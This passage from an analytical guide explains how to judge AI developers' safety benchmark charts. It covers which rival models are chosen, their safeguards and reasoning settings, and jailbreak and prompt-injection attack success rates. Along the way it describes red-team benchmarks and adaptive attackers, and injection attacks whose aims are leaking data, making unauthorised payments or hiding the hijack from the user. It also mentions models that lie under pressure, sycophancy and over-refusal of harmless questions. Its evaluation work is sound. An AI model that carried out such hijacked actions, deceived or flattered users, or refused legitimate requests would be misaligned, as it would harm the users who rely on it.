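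Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that Meta tested the new mode on a selection of its April tests and reused the April results for other companies' models. The June safety table mostly matches this account. Of its 18 rival scores, 15 are identical to April's, and the other three differ by between 0.7 and 2.3 points. One of those differences changes a ranking on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Opus 4.6's honesty score is 83.4 in April and 82.4 in June, so Contemplating, at 82.5, ranks above it in June but would have ranked below it on the April figure. The change in Opus 4.6's score may be a typing error, and a 0.1-point lead shouldn't decide anything.

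Reusing old scores is a reasonable shortcut for an interim report, but it weakens the claim in the report's opening summary that Contemplating shows "state-of-the-art refusal" of dangerous requests in chemistry and biology. On BioTIER, the biological test, Contemplating refused 95.4% of requests, the same as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.6 twice by June, so the tie is very weak evidence that Contemplating was state of the art then. Meta's claim is better supported on the chemical test, where Contemplating refused 99.8% of requests and the best rival refused 97.6%.

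**Opus 5.** Anthropic included all three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna). This handles the problem of tiers best, because readers can look up the model they would actually buy. It is less clear which Meta model was tested, because the text refers only to "Muse Spark" and Meta had released version 1.1 fifteen days earlier. The version matters because this was the most robust rival in the comparison. The original Muse Spark had done worse than the three rivals in Meta's table on Gray Swan's previous benchmark, so version 1.1 is a little more likely, although a different set of attacks could also have changed the order.

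The chart used Gemini 3.1 Pro to represent Google, and its caption has a warning that this model's results are not directly comparable. The benchmark's attacks came from a competition in which contestants had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro, so many of the attacks were particularly well suited to it. The model was also 155 days old by then. Anyone using the chart to judge Google should check whether a newer Google model was on sale and look for its results elsewhere.

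In July, Anthropic kept the affected Google model and attached a warning. Since Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, its rule has been to report results only for models that nobody had targeted in the competitions behind the benchmark, and it has dropped some older models as a result. The rule is fair to rivals, because targeted models usually do worse and including them would have made Fable 5.1 look better. It also allowed Gray Swan's benchmark to grow from 28 scenarios to 37. However, the rule can exclude a rival's main model regardless of its age, and Anthropic's explanation doesn't name the models it removed. Readers who count how many days old the rival models are therefore can't tell whether a missing model was removed under the rule or never tested.

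A reader can't take the missing results from the July chart, because the attacks changed. The success rate against Opus 5 within fifteen attempts was 2.0% on the July version and 4.8% on the September version.

The September results also show that a smaller rival isn't necessarily easier to beat. The most robust model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, at 9.2% within fifteen attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%, and Fable 5.1 was at 1.0%. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, though, the most capable model was also the most robust. So readers can't assume that a comparison with a company's smaller model favors the developer who made the chart. It was also hard to find an equally capable rival for Fable 5.1 at the time. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a long review of the system card, calls it the most capable public model at its release "by a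 healthy margin".

### Innocent reasons for leaving a rival out

Testing has to end before publication, so a chart can't include a model released after that point. This is the most common good reason for leaving out a rival, and the easiest to check, because it depends on the model's release date. The Opus 4.5 chart suggests the delay before publication can be as short as six days for a fixed set of recorded attacks. Tests with human attackers or raters take longer, so a gap of several weeks would be understandable.

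Lack of access is a good reason to leave a rival model out of a chart, and it applied to Muse Spark during its private preview. But developers can get access to most leading models. Meta used GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's cloud service, Opus 4.6 through Amazon's and Gemini 3.1 Pro through Google's, all of which sell access to ordinary business customers.

Cost is a fairly weak reason to leave a rival out of automated tests. Gray Swan's September benchmark used 7,124 runs of Fable 5.1. If each run used 50,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, which is only a guess at a typical length, adding a rival would cost about $590 at GPT-5.1's launch prices and about $4,300 at Fable 5.1's. Runs ten times longer would cost about $43,000 at Fable 5.1's prices, which is still small compared with the cost of launching a leading model. Staff time might well cost more than the tokens. Cost becomes a serious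 obstacle when people have to judge the answers or invent the attacks, because every extra model needs more hours of paid work.

The last common reason is that a rival refuses so often that its score no longer measures what the test was designed to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of Claude Fable 5, gives an example. The testing firm Vals AI first let an older model, Opus 4.8, answer the graduate-level science questions that Fable 5 refused, and Fable 5 came second with 93.18%. When the firm counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and came 94th. Both scores are correct, but a chart that showed only one would badly mislead readers about the model's knowledge of science.

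Refusals and safeguards can distort safety tests too. If a model refuses the user's harmless task before it reads the hidden instruction, the attack fails and the model gets credit for resisting it. A safeguard can also send requests to a different model from the one named on the chart. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response, because a safeguard against misuse redirected them. A competitor who ran that test and labelled the bar "Fable 5.1" would mostly have been measuring Opus 4.8, a model from May. In such a case, it is better to leave the rival out and say why, or to print the share of redirected requests beside its bar.

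### Telling these reasons from selective omission

Leaving out a rival helps the developer only if that rival would have scored well, so the most useful evidence is what was already known about the missing model when the chart came out. For GPT-5.5, which Meta left out in April, this evidence suggests that Meta wasn't choosing rivals to make Muse Spark look better. OpenAI's own score for GPT-5.5 on known prompt injections was slightly lower than GPT-5.4's, so the newer model might have been easier for Muse Spark to beat on that measure. However, OpenAI used a different test from Meta's, and the argument doesn't apply to refusals or honesty.

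Gaps within a document are also informative, because a developer that wanted to hide defeats would drop a rival from the tests that rival wins and keep it in the others. Meta's April scorecard of safety and behaviour has results in all 72 rival cells, including those in the rows where Muse Spark comes last. The gaps are all in the separate scorecard of dangerous abilities, and several have a visible cause. For some of the hacking tests, Meta took rivals' results from their developers' system cards, so it could fill those cells only if the developer had published a figure.

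A developer's reason for leaving out a rival should apply equally to every model. A developer can't leave out one rival as "too recent" if the chart includes another released on the same day with the same kind of access. Recency also can't excuse xAI's absence from the Opus 4.5 chart. A technical rule is more convincing if the developer applies it to its own models and keeps it at the next release, when it may be less convenient. Anthropic's rule about competition targets is too new to judge that way.

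The next chart in the series is often the best evidence of why a developer used outdated rivals. If the old scores were only a stopgap, the developer should replace them when it next runs the full set of tests. Meta did so in its report on Muse Spark 1.1, published 36 days after the Contemplating report, by moving to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Convenience is therefore by far the best explanation for its reuse of old scores in June.

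It would be hard for an outsider to prove that a developer had a rival's result and left it out because the rival won. A leaked table or a statement from the firm that ran the test could prove it. Without such evidence, the most suspicious pattern would be an easily available rival being repeatedly left out, without explanation, of tests it is known to do well on. None of the five charts shows that pattern, although xAI's absence in November 2025 is still unexplained.

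### What a fair chart discloses

Meta's April report is a good example of how to do most of this. It gives the rivals' names and versions, identifies the service Meta used to access each one, and explains many of the missing results. Its description of the method doesn't say when the rivals were tested. That date matters even when the version is right, because companies can change a model or its safeguards without changing the name.

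The chart or its caption should give the exact version of each rival model and the dates of the tests. It should name any newer comparable model that came out before publication and any model that a selection rule excluded, and give a reason for leaving out any leading developer. If a rival developer sells a model in several sizes, the chart should include more than one size or give a reason for using only one.

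Meta could have done this in two sentences below its April scorecard, such as these (the test dates are invented): "We tested rival models between 16 March and 2 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 (16 April) and GPT-5.5 (23 April) came out after testing ended."

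## Checking the settings each model was tested under

A chart can be unfair even if it includes the right rivals in the right versions, because the developer may have tested them under different conditions from its own model. The most important settings are the safeguards around the model, how the tester accessed it and the reasoning effort. Developers rarely print these on the chart, so readers usually have to find them in the system card.

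### Where to look

The table's caption and any symbols in it are the best place to start. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 refused 93.75% of harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, while Mythos 5 refused 85.71%. According to the caption, the Opus figure is an average of runs with and without reasoning, but the Mythos figure comes only from runs with reasoning. The two figures therefore describe different conditions, though the difference between the models may well be real.

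The next place to look is the general section on method, usually near the front, where the developer sets out the rules for the whole document. Anthropic says its results include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. Meta uses "Muse Spark" for the bare model and "Meta AI" for the deployed system. Both companies make exceptions, which they tend to mention in footnotes or in the paragraph just before a result. Appendices are also worth searching because they sometimes contain a figure that the main table lacks.

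### The asterisk in Meta's scorecard

Notes on test settings can be scattered, as they are for the refusal rows in Meta's April scorecard. These rows compare Meta's deployed system with rivals reached through APIs (interfaces for software developers). Meta marks the four tests with an asterisk and explains in the caption that it means the deployed system. It discloses the API access in a footnote eight pages later, where it adds that the rivals' scores don't reflect any extra guardrails or system prompts in their own apps.

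The table below gives the scorecard's figures for the four tests, as percentages of harmful requests refused. The two figures for the bare model aren't in the scorecard and come from elsewhere in the report.

| Refusal test | Muse Spark, deployed | Muse Spark, bare | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER (biological threats) | 98.0 | None given | 95.4 | 75.4 | 59.2 |
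| Chemical agents | 99.4 | None given | 97.6 | 88.4 | 96.6 |
| Severe cyber misuse | 99.6 | 99.8 | 94.9 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Social engineering | 99.9 | 31.2 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 86.9 |

In section 2.1.3 of the report, where Meta describes its protections against chemical and biological misuse, every refusal chart shows Meta AI rather than the bare model. Readers therefore can't tell whether Muse Spark without the safeguards refuses more of these requests than Opus 4.6, which is only 2.6 points behind on BioTIER and 1.8 points behind on the chemical test. Muse Spark's leads over GPT-5.4 and Gemini on BioTIER are much larger, at 22.6 and 38.8 points, but safeguards could account for even those, since they added 68.7 points on social engineering.

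The same section has slightly different BioTIER scores for two of the rivals, 74.7% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for Gemini. The difference doesn't change the order of the models, and Meta doesn't explain it.

Indirect evidence suggests that the bare model refuses far fewer biological questions than the product, Meta AI. HPCT is a 100-question test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, and the biosecurity group SecureBio labelled 87 of the questions as ones that a model should refuse. Meta AI refused 94.3% of those, or about 82. Yet Muse Spark scored 55.7 on HPCT in Meta's table of dangerous abilities. A model that refused 82 questions could not score that high if refusals counted as wrong answers. The evidence is weak, though, because some scores in that table come from a version of Muse Spark without safety training, and this may be one of them.

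Readers can make the comparison themselves in the other two rows. The bare model did slightly better than the deployed system on severe cyber misuse, so Meta's extra safeguards don't explain Muse Spark's lead there. On social engineering, the bare model would have come last by a long way. But that comparison would be unfair to Meta, which assumes the rivals' APIs have some safeguards of their own.

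Meta had a good reason to test the deployed system. At launch, the public could use Muse Spark only through Meta AI, so the product's refusals matter most in judging whether the release was safe. The labelling is harder to defend, because the detailed charts correctly attribute the 98.0% to "Meta AI", but the scorecard lists it under "Muse Spark", which makes it look like a result for the model itself.

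### Rows that lean the other way

In the scorecard's jailbreak rows, the mismatch is reversed. Meta reports results for Muse Spark without surrounding safeguards. For the rival models, it had cloud providers turn off their optional safety filters, but any checks built into a rival's own service stayed on. Meta warns that it may therefore be comparing its model with "composite systems". Because it describes these arrangements in its red-teaming chapter, it is unclear whether they also applied to the refusal tests.

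Muse Spark had by far the lowest attack success rate in Meta's test of jailbreaks for cyber misuse. However, Meta accessed the rival models through business agreements, which it notes may come with looser content policies than the rivals' public apps. Some of Muse Spark's lead may therefore reflect what the rivals allow their business customers to do.

A deployed system isn't always safer than the bare model. On StrongREJECT v2, attacks succeeded 52.0% of the time against Meta AI in its Thinking mode and 44.6% against the bare Muse Spark. Meta attributes most of this gap to the product's system prompt, which made the model more willing to meet specific requests. The product's rate was 63% until Meta revised the prompt shortly before launch. Anthropic also found that when Opus 5's safeguards passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8, the combined system scored slightly worse on some measures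 of alignment than Opus 5 alone, although Anthropic still considers the combination safer overall.

A developer that mixes bare and deployed results in one table could have used whichever figure looked better. Meta's report makes it possible to check, because it gives results for both the bare model and Meta AI's Thinking mode for at least nine rows of the scorecard. In five of those rows, the scorecard uses the less flattering result. On requests for help with cyberattacks using software tools, for example, it lists the bare model's compliance rate of 2.4% instead of the product's 0.5%. So Meta seems to have chosen by type of test and not by result. As a consequence, the scorecard combines the product's refusals with the bare model's false refusals, a combination that no user encounters.

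### Rivals that may have had extra protection

In Anthropic's Opus 5 comparison on indirect prompt injection, the Claude models ran without extra safeguards, but the rivals may have had some. Any mismatch should therefore favour the rivals, the reverse of Meta's asterisked rows. The usual safeguards would probably have widened Opus 5's lead. In Anthropic's separate coding tests, probes that check incoming material for hidden instructions cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%.

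Anthropic's note about safeguards is easy to miss because it is in the paragraph before the chart, not the caption. In the caption, Anthropic says only that all the models used extended thinking (its name for reasoning) and that Gemini's results aren't directly comparable. A reader who knew the card's general rule but saw only the chart and caption would conclude that the Claude models had their safeguards on.

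Uncertainty about the rivals' safeguards also makes the chart poor evidence of how the rivals compare with each other. If one company's endpoint had a filter and another's didn't, that alone could explain the gap between Muse Spark (16.5%) and the most capable GPT-5.6 model (20.0%).

Anthropic also left out its production safeguards when it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent in September, and it reported that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model it had evaluated. The practice is more credible because Anthropic kept to it when the result was unflattering.

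Sometimes only a model's name indicates which safeguards it has, as with Fable and Mythos. Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 strong safeguards against misuse in biology, so if a competitor includes it in a chart of refusals on biology requests, its score will probably reflect those safeguards as well as the model's training.

### How much reasoning can change a score

A single setting can greatly change a model's safety score. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models without product filters or system prompts. They included xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off, and kept everything else the same. Multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker adapts over several messages, succeeded 88.30% of the time without reasoning and 43.47% with it. For single prompts, the success rate fell from 34.15% to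 23.98%. Conley and Chang ran about 466 multi-turn attacks per model on average, so the multi-turn difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Someone could have made Grok look bad by leaving reasoning off and still labeled the bar with the correct model name. The setting also affects the order of a chart. With reasoning off, Grok did worse than Gemini 3 Pro, whose multi-turn rate was 73.35%, but with reasoning on it did much better than Gemini.

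Reasoning doesn't always make a model safer, as Opus 4.8's results in browser tests showed, and its effect can differ between models on the same test. In Meta's test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), extra reasoning lowered Muse Spark's rate from 62.9% to 57.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate is 65.6% in the scorecard and 68.9% at high reasoning. Anthropic found that reasoning cut the success rate of injections against Sonnet 5 in computer-use tests from 6.04% to 2.25%, but injections against Opus 5 succeeded slightly more often with reasoning (0.54%) than without (0.39%). If a developer doesn't say which reasoning setting it used, readers can't adjust for the setting by assuming that more reasoning helps.

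The scores in a single column may also come from different settings. A later chart in Meta's April report confirms that the FORTRESS jailbreak score in the GPT-5.4 column came from GPT-5.4 Pro, and shows that the Opus 4.6 score came from that model's "max" setting. Meta explains that Scale AI, the testing company that ran the evaluation, hadn't used the same configurations as the rest of the report, so Meta took the closest available. Muse Spark came third of four on this test, with a risk score of 20.3, behind GPT-5.4 Pro (14.8) and Opus 4.6 (13.0). Ordinary GPT-5.4 might have done better or worse than Pro, so Muse Spark's rank among the models named in the scorecard is uncertain.

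### Default, recommended or matched settings

A tester can leave each model on its default settings, use the settings its developer recommends, or try to give every model the same settings. All three choices are defensible, and they can produce different charts.

Testing models at their default settings shows what customers get if they change nothing, and anyone can reproduce the setup. But one company's default may have reasoning turned on while another's doesn't, so the chart partly compares the companies' product decisions. That is fine for a buyer, who is affected by those decisions, but it is a poor basis for claims about which model has the better safety training.

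Meta mostly used the settings that its rivals recommended or chose for their own official capability reports, and it set reasoning effort to high for all three models. This protects Meta from the charge that it handicapped the rival models. However, developers generally choose these settings to get the best performance on difficult tasks, and those settings may not make a model safest.

Test settings are hard to match across models. Each company defines "high" effort for itself, so the same word can mean different amounts of reasoning. Meta notes that for Opus 4.6, the high setting encourages more reasoning but doesn't force it. Even an identical numerical limit can affect models unequally. In a test of how well models could carry out social engineering, Meta capped the open models' replies at 1,024 tokens because its partner, Charlemagne Labs, had limited resources. The cap cut off half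 of Kimi K2.5's replies and fewer than 6% of any other model's. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that Kimi's score may be too low as a result.

Safeguards are harder still to match. A developer can test its own model without safeguards, but it can't remove a filter that a competitor runs behind its API. Comparing finished products avoids that problem, but companies update their apps often, and apps are awkward to test automatically. Meta built a special endpoint to test Meta AI, which no competitor could have done. Even that endpoint lacked the product's monitoring for misuse, so the "deployed" scores don't exactly reflect what a user of the app would have experienced.

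Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an independent index of refusals, takes another approach by testing each model as a motivated attacker could use it. Artificial Analysis reaches closed models through their developers' own endpoints and runs open models locally without safety filters, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. The conditions are deliberately unequal, to reflect how each model could be misused. By this standard, Meta's asterisked rows are more reasonable than they first appear, because in April an attacker could reach Muse Spark only through Meta AI but could reach the rivals through an API.

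Default settings are probably the best choice for the main result, since most readers want to know what they would be buying. The developer should then add a second result for its own model, with reasoning or safeguards changed, to show how much the setting matters. This takes little extra work, and Anthropic already does it for its own models in its coding, computer-use and browser tests. Where the developer can't match the safeguards, it should follow the Opus 5 comparison and let the difference count against its own model. A win is then convincing, and although a loss is harder to interpret, it is fairer for the developer to bear that ambiguity than for its rivals to.

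### What a chart must state

For each model in the chart, including its own, the developer should state:

- whether it tested the bare model or a deployed system, and which filters were on, off or unknown;
- how it reached the model: the developer's own API, another company's cloud service or a consumer app;
- whether reasoning was on, at what level and with what limit on length;
- what system prompt it used, if any;
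- whether it chose default, recommended or matched settings, and where it made exceptions.

Developers should mark any exception on the score it affects. Meta put its asterisks on the names of the tests, so readers could think it had tested every model in those rows as a deployed system.

Meta discloses most of this information somewhere in its 157-page document, and it deserves credit for naming the cloud service and reasoning effort for each rival. It should have labeled the four scores for its deployed system "Meta AI" on the scorecard and put the bare model's score beside each one. Anthropic gives less detail about its rivals and doesn't list the exact access route or reasoning level for each one beside its chart. It should add both to the caption, along with its sentence about safeguards.

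## Checking refusal, jailbreak and prompt-injection metrics

Even with well-chosen rivals and equal settings, the same results can show a large lead or a modest one, depending on which number the developer reports. A model can also get a high refusal rate by refusing harmless requests. The chart for Claude Opus 4.5 is a useful example because it gives three numbers for each model, and Anthropic's later system cards help explain them.

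### The lead at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Willison transcribed the chart on the day of the launch. It covers five models, all with reasoning on, and gives the attack success rate (in per cent) at three values of k. The last two rows of the table below are additions that compare Gemini 3 Pro with Opus 4.5.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 33.6 | 63.0 |
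| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3 | 41.9 | 72.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3 | 51.1 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 60.7 | 92.0 |
| Gemini's rate divided by Opus 4.5's | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini's rate minus Opus 4.5's (points) | 7.8 | 27.1 | 29.0 |

Opus 4.5 has the lowest rate in every column, so the claim that it was harder to trick than these two rivals holds whatever the value of k, but the size of its lead over Gemini depends on k. An attacker was 2.7 times as likely to succeed against Gemini as against Opus 4.5 with one attempt, but only 1.5 times as likely with a hundred. A developer looking for a striking headline would quote the single-attempt figure, while Google would presumably prefer the hundred-attempt figure.

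The size of Opus 4.5's lead over Gemini also depends on how we compare the same bars. In percentage points, the lead grows with k, from 7.8 to 29.0. The ratio of attack success rates shrinks, mainly because no rate can pass 100%, which leaves the weaker model little room to get worse. If we count the cases in which all hundred attempts failed, the figures are 37.0% for Opus 4.5 and 8.0% for Gemini, a ratio of 4.6.

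Gemini was 0.1 points better than GPT-5.1 at one attempt but 4.2 points worse at a hundred, so a chart of only the single-attempt results would have shown them as nearly equal.

The most relevant k depends on the attacker. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page may get only one chance with each agent that reads it, although the page may reach thousands of agents. A user trying to jailbreak a chatbot can make many attempts. Anthropic reported all three values, so readers can pick the one closest to their situation.

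### Why a hundred attempts add less than expected

If each attempt were independent and had the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. For Opus 4.5, p is 4.7%, so the formula gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the chart shows 33.6% and 63.0%. The rivals' rates after ten attempts are also below the formula's result of about 74% for each.

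The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The 4.7% is an average across scenarios where attacks often succeed and scenarios where they almost never do. Ten failures in a row suggest that the scenario is a hard one, so the eleventh attempt will probably fail too. The attacks also resemble one another, so when one fails, similar ones are likely to fail as well.

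A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. If no attack ever worked against Opus 4.5 in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt worked 7.5% of the time in the rest, the success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly those on the chart. The real pattern is surely less tidy. The same kind of calculation gives 71% for Gemini after ten attempts, but the real figure was 60.7%, so Gemini's scenarios can't divide neatly into breakable and unbreakable ones.

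The 63% figure may combine uses of Opus 4.5 that were nearly safe from a persistent attacker with others that were nearly certain to fail, and the chart doesn't separate them. Because the risk can vary this way, readers can't calculate the rate at a hundred attempts from the rate at one, so they have no way to recover it when a developer prints only the single-attempt rate.

### Which attacks the bars count

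In the launch post, Anthropic introduced the chart by describing attacks that "smuggle in deceptive instructions", which sounds like indirect injection. The chart's title uses the vaguer phrase "prompt-injection style attacks". The system card has two charts that could be the source, one for indirect injection alone and one that also covers direct injection and jailbreaks.

The post almost certainly used the combined figures. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, gave Opus 4.5's rate for indirect injection alone as 16.5% at a hundred attempts, compared with 63.0% in the post. Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected some grading errors in the meantime, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But the corrections would have had to remove about three-quarters of the successful attacks to explain the whole difference.

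Two smaller clues are consistent with this. In the earlier card, Anthropic ranked Sonnet 4.5 second and Haiku 4.5 third on the combined test, the same order as in the post. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on the card, thezvi quotes the 4.7% figure just after remarking that "direct attacks still often worked".

The loose label made Opus 4.5 look more vulnerable to hidden instructions than it was. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* explained prompt injection as slipping in hidden instructions and reported the 63%. A company worried about malicious emails would have overestimated the risk from that number. The label probably didn't create the model's lead over rivals, because the card reports that Opus 4.5 beat them on both charts.

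Direct attacks come from a malicious user and indirect attacks come from outsiders who hijack an honest user's task, so the two belong on separate charts. Anthropic cited this difference when it dropped direct attacks from the Opus 4.6 card, because the card's section on prompt injection was about outsiders.

### How ART selects its attacks

The attacks come from ART (Agent Red Teaming), a benchmark that Gray Swan built from the attacks in its public competition. They are designed to make a model reveal confidential information, pursue an aim that conflicts with its task, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action, such as making an unauthorised payment. Gray Swan chose attacks with high transfer rates, meaning they had worked against several models, not only the one the contestant was attacking.

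Selecting attacks that transfer between models is a sensible way to build a test for models that don't exist yet. An attack that exploits one model's quirk is little help in testing any other, and a collection of such attacks would mostly lower the score of whichever model the contestants had spent the most time on. But selecting for transfer also affects the results.

Every attack in the set had already succeeded against several models, so The Decoder was right to call them "very strong". The absolute rate of 4.7% is therefore not the chance that an ordinary malicious email would work.

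The selection also favours models that differ from the ones the contestants attacked. The recorded attacks can reveal only weaknesses that several earlier models shared. If a new model has a weakness of its own, perhaps to instructions in an unusual file format, the set will miss it and the model's score will be too high. A developer that has trained its model against familiar styles of attack also gets full credit, whether or not the model would resist an unfamiliar one. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro all came out after the competition, so at least none of them had been a target.

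Gray Swan withholds the test scenarios and the models' responses from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not train on the test itself. This makes the result more believable but harder to investigate. On indirect injection, Opus 4.6 did worse with reasoning on than with it off (attack success rates of 21.7% and 14.8% at a hundred attempts), the opposite of earlier Claude models. Anthropic reported this but could not examine the failures to find the cause.

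In the competition, indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones, yet adding direct attacks and jailbreaks to the benchmark raised every model's attack success rate. Selection may also explain this apparent contradiction, because the competition's figures count every attempt, including clumsy ones, while the benchmark includes only attacks that had already worked. The success rate of a type of attack in an open competition is therefore a poor guide to how hard that type will be in a benchmark built from it.

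### What changes when the attacker adapts

Opus 4.5's computer-use results show how much a good score can depend on a weak attacker. In November 2025, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice, to attack the model while it operated a screen as a person would. With reasoning on, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack, even when Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic concluded that the model had "fully saturated" the test and promised to develop stronger attackers.

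Anthropic kept the promise, and the stronger version of Shade did far better against Opus 4.5, which had scored zero three months earlier. The Opus 4.6 card shows that single attempts against Opus 4.5 with reasoning on succeeded 28.0% of the time, and that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios.

The models' ranking also changed. With reasoning off, the first attacker succeeded on a single attempt 0.71% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 28.4% against Sonnet 4.5. With the stronger attacker, the figures were 35.4% and 19.0%, so Sonnet 4.5 did better. At 200 attempts, Opus 4.5 was still slightly better, at 85.7% against 92.9%. A chart could therefore put either model first, depending on the attacker and the number of attempts.

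Jailbreak test results also depend heavily on whether the attacker can respond to the model's replies. In the Cisco study by Conley and Chang, attackers who could adapt over several messages succeeded against the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast more than twice as often as single prompts did, yet either result could be labeled "jailbreak success rate".

An adaptive test isn't automatically fairer, though, because the attacker may have had more practice on one model than another. In its coding tests for Sonnet 5, Anthropic warned that Shade had trained against Sonnet 4.6, which probably raised that model's rates. The conditions can also be harsher than real life. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive", because the attacker practises on the exact test scenarios and gets many attempts. A real attacker usually can't see the target's setup and risks detection with each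 attempt.

Differences in capability can also distort the results. A less capable browsing agent may never reach the page with the hidden instruction, and if the tester counts that as a failed attack, the agent looks safer than it is. For its Chrome extension, Anthropic avoided this by counting only the injections each model encountered. A chart that compares agents of different ability should use the same method or rely on tests that expose every model to every attack, as Anthropic's later browser tests did.

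### The benchmark that replaced ART

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had replaced ART with a benchmark of indirect prompt injection (IPI) that Gray Swan had built with several partners. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. As with ART, the attacks come from a competition, and the builders chose them for transfer. The scenarios cover tool use, as ART did, but also coding and computer use. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

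The benchmark builds on an earlier competition with a stricter definition of success. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes that competition, in which 464 contestants had to hijack an agent and keep the user from noticing. Requiring concealment lowers the success rate, because an attack doesn't count if the agent does the harmful thing and then mentions it to the user. Anthropic doesn't mention concealment in its description of the 28 new scenarios. Anyone comparing the benchmark with another needs to know whether these scenarios require it.

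The Opus 5 card gives these rates, in per cent:

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Muse Spark | Not given in the text | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given in the text | 20.8 |

Opus 5 has a large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol whether an attacker gets one attempt or fifteen. Within fifteen attempts, an attacker was ten times as likely to succeed against Sol. For a single attempt, the ratio is about fifteen, but it could be anywhere from about 12 to 21 because Anthropic rounded Opus 5's rate to 0.2%. When a rate is this close to zero, the difference in percentage points is safer to quote than the ratio.

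Anthropic also notes that one attempt against Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than fifteen attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%). Comparing models at different values of k is normally a mistake, but this comparison is sound because the fourteen extra attempts could only raise the success rate against Opus 5.

Anthropic said it retired ART because Claude models were already scoring near the maximum. That is a convincing reason to stop using it to compare successive Claude models, but a less convincing reason to stop comparing Claude with its rivals, because a test can still separate a company that scores near the top from others that don't. However, retiring ART didn't hide a defeat, because Anthropic published results from both ART and the new benchmark in the Sonnet 5 card, and Sonnet 5 beat every other company's model on each. Those models included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which nobody had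 attacked in the competition behind the new benchmark.

The new benchmark is also better because its tasks are closer to what agents now do, and because it shows differences between models within fifteen attempts, which makes it relevant to attackers who can't keep trying indefinitely. Other developers should copy the practice of publishing results from both benchmarks once before dropping the old one.

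The change does make it easy to draw false comparisons over time. Opus 4.5 and Muse Spark both had a rate of 16.5%, but Opus 4.5's was for indirect injection on ART with a hundred attempts, while Muse Spark's was on the new benchmark with fifteen attempts and different attacks in different scenarios. The drop from 63.0% in Opus 4.5's launch chart to 2.0% in Opus 5's comes partly from the smaller k and from leaving out direct attacks, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic cut the risk by a factor of thirty.

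Like ART, the new benchmark is a static test, and Anthropic's own models rank in a different order on adaptive tests from the same card. The table gives success rates in per cent, all with reasoning on and without extra safeguards. The last three columns are for single attempts.

| Model | IPI benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 3.70 |
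| Mythos 5 | 2.6 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 29.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.03 | 7.14 | 31.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9 | 0.31 | 2.25 | 0.93 |

Sonnet 5 is last of the four on the static benchmark but first in the coding and browser tests. Mythos 5 is nearly level with Opus 5 on the static benchmark but was eight times as vulnerable in the browser. Anthropic puts these results in the same section as the chart of rivals and acknowledges where Opus 5 loses. The results show that a static rate for one kind of task can be a very poor guide to another. They don't show that the order of Opus 5 and its rivals would change under an adaptive attack, and the gaps between Opus 5 and those rivals are much larger than the 3.9 points that separate these four on the benchmark.

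For Sonnet 5, Anthropic and Gray Swan gathered some adaptive evidence about rivals in a week-long contest, where experts attacked several companies' models in 11 new scenarios for prize money. The organisers hid the models' identities, which stopped contestants from concentrating on a company they wanted to embarrass. Attacks succeeded 0.19% of the time against both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Claude models had no extra safeguards, while the others may have had some. The contest supports a claim about rivals better than any chart of recorded attacks, because contestants could adapt to what each model did.

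Pooling hides differences between categories here too. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied overall, but Sonnet 5 did better in coding (0.1% against 0.41%) and worse in tool use (0.35% against 0%). With a larger share of coding scenarios, Sonnet 5 would probably have scored better overall.

Anthropic was still setting up the equivalent contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's card. Opus 5's lead over other companies' models was therefore based only on recorded attacks, and Anthropic could usefully have said so beside the launch chart.

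### Why refusals need a second number

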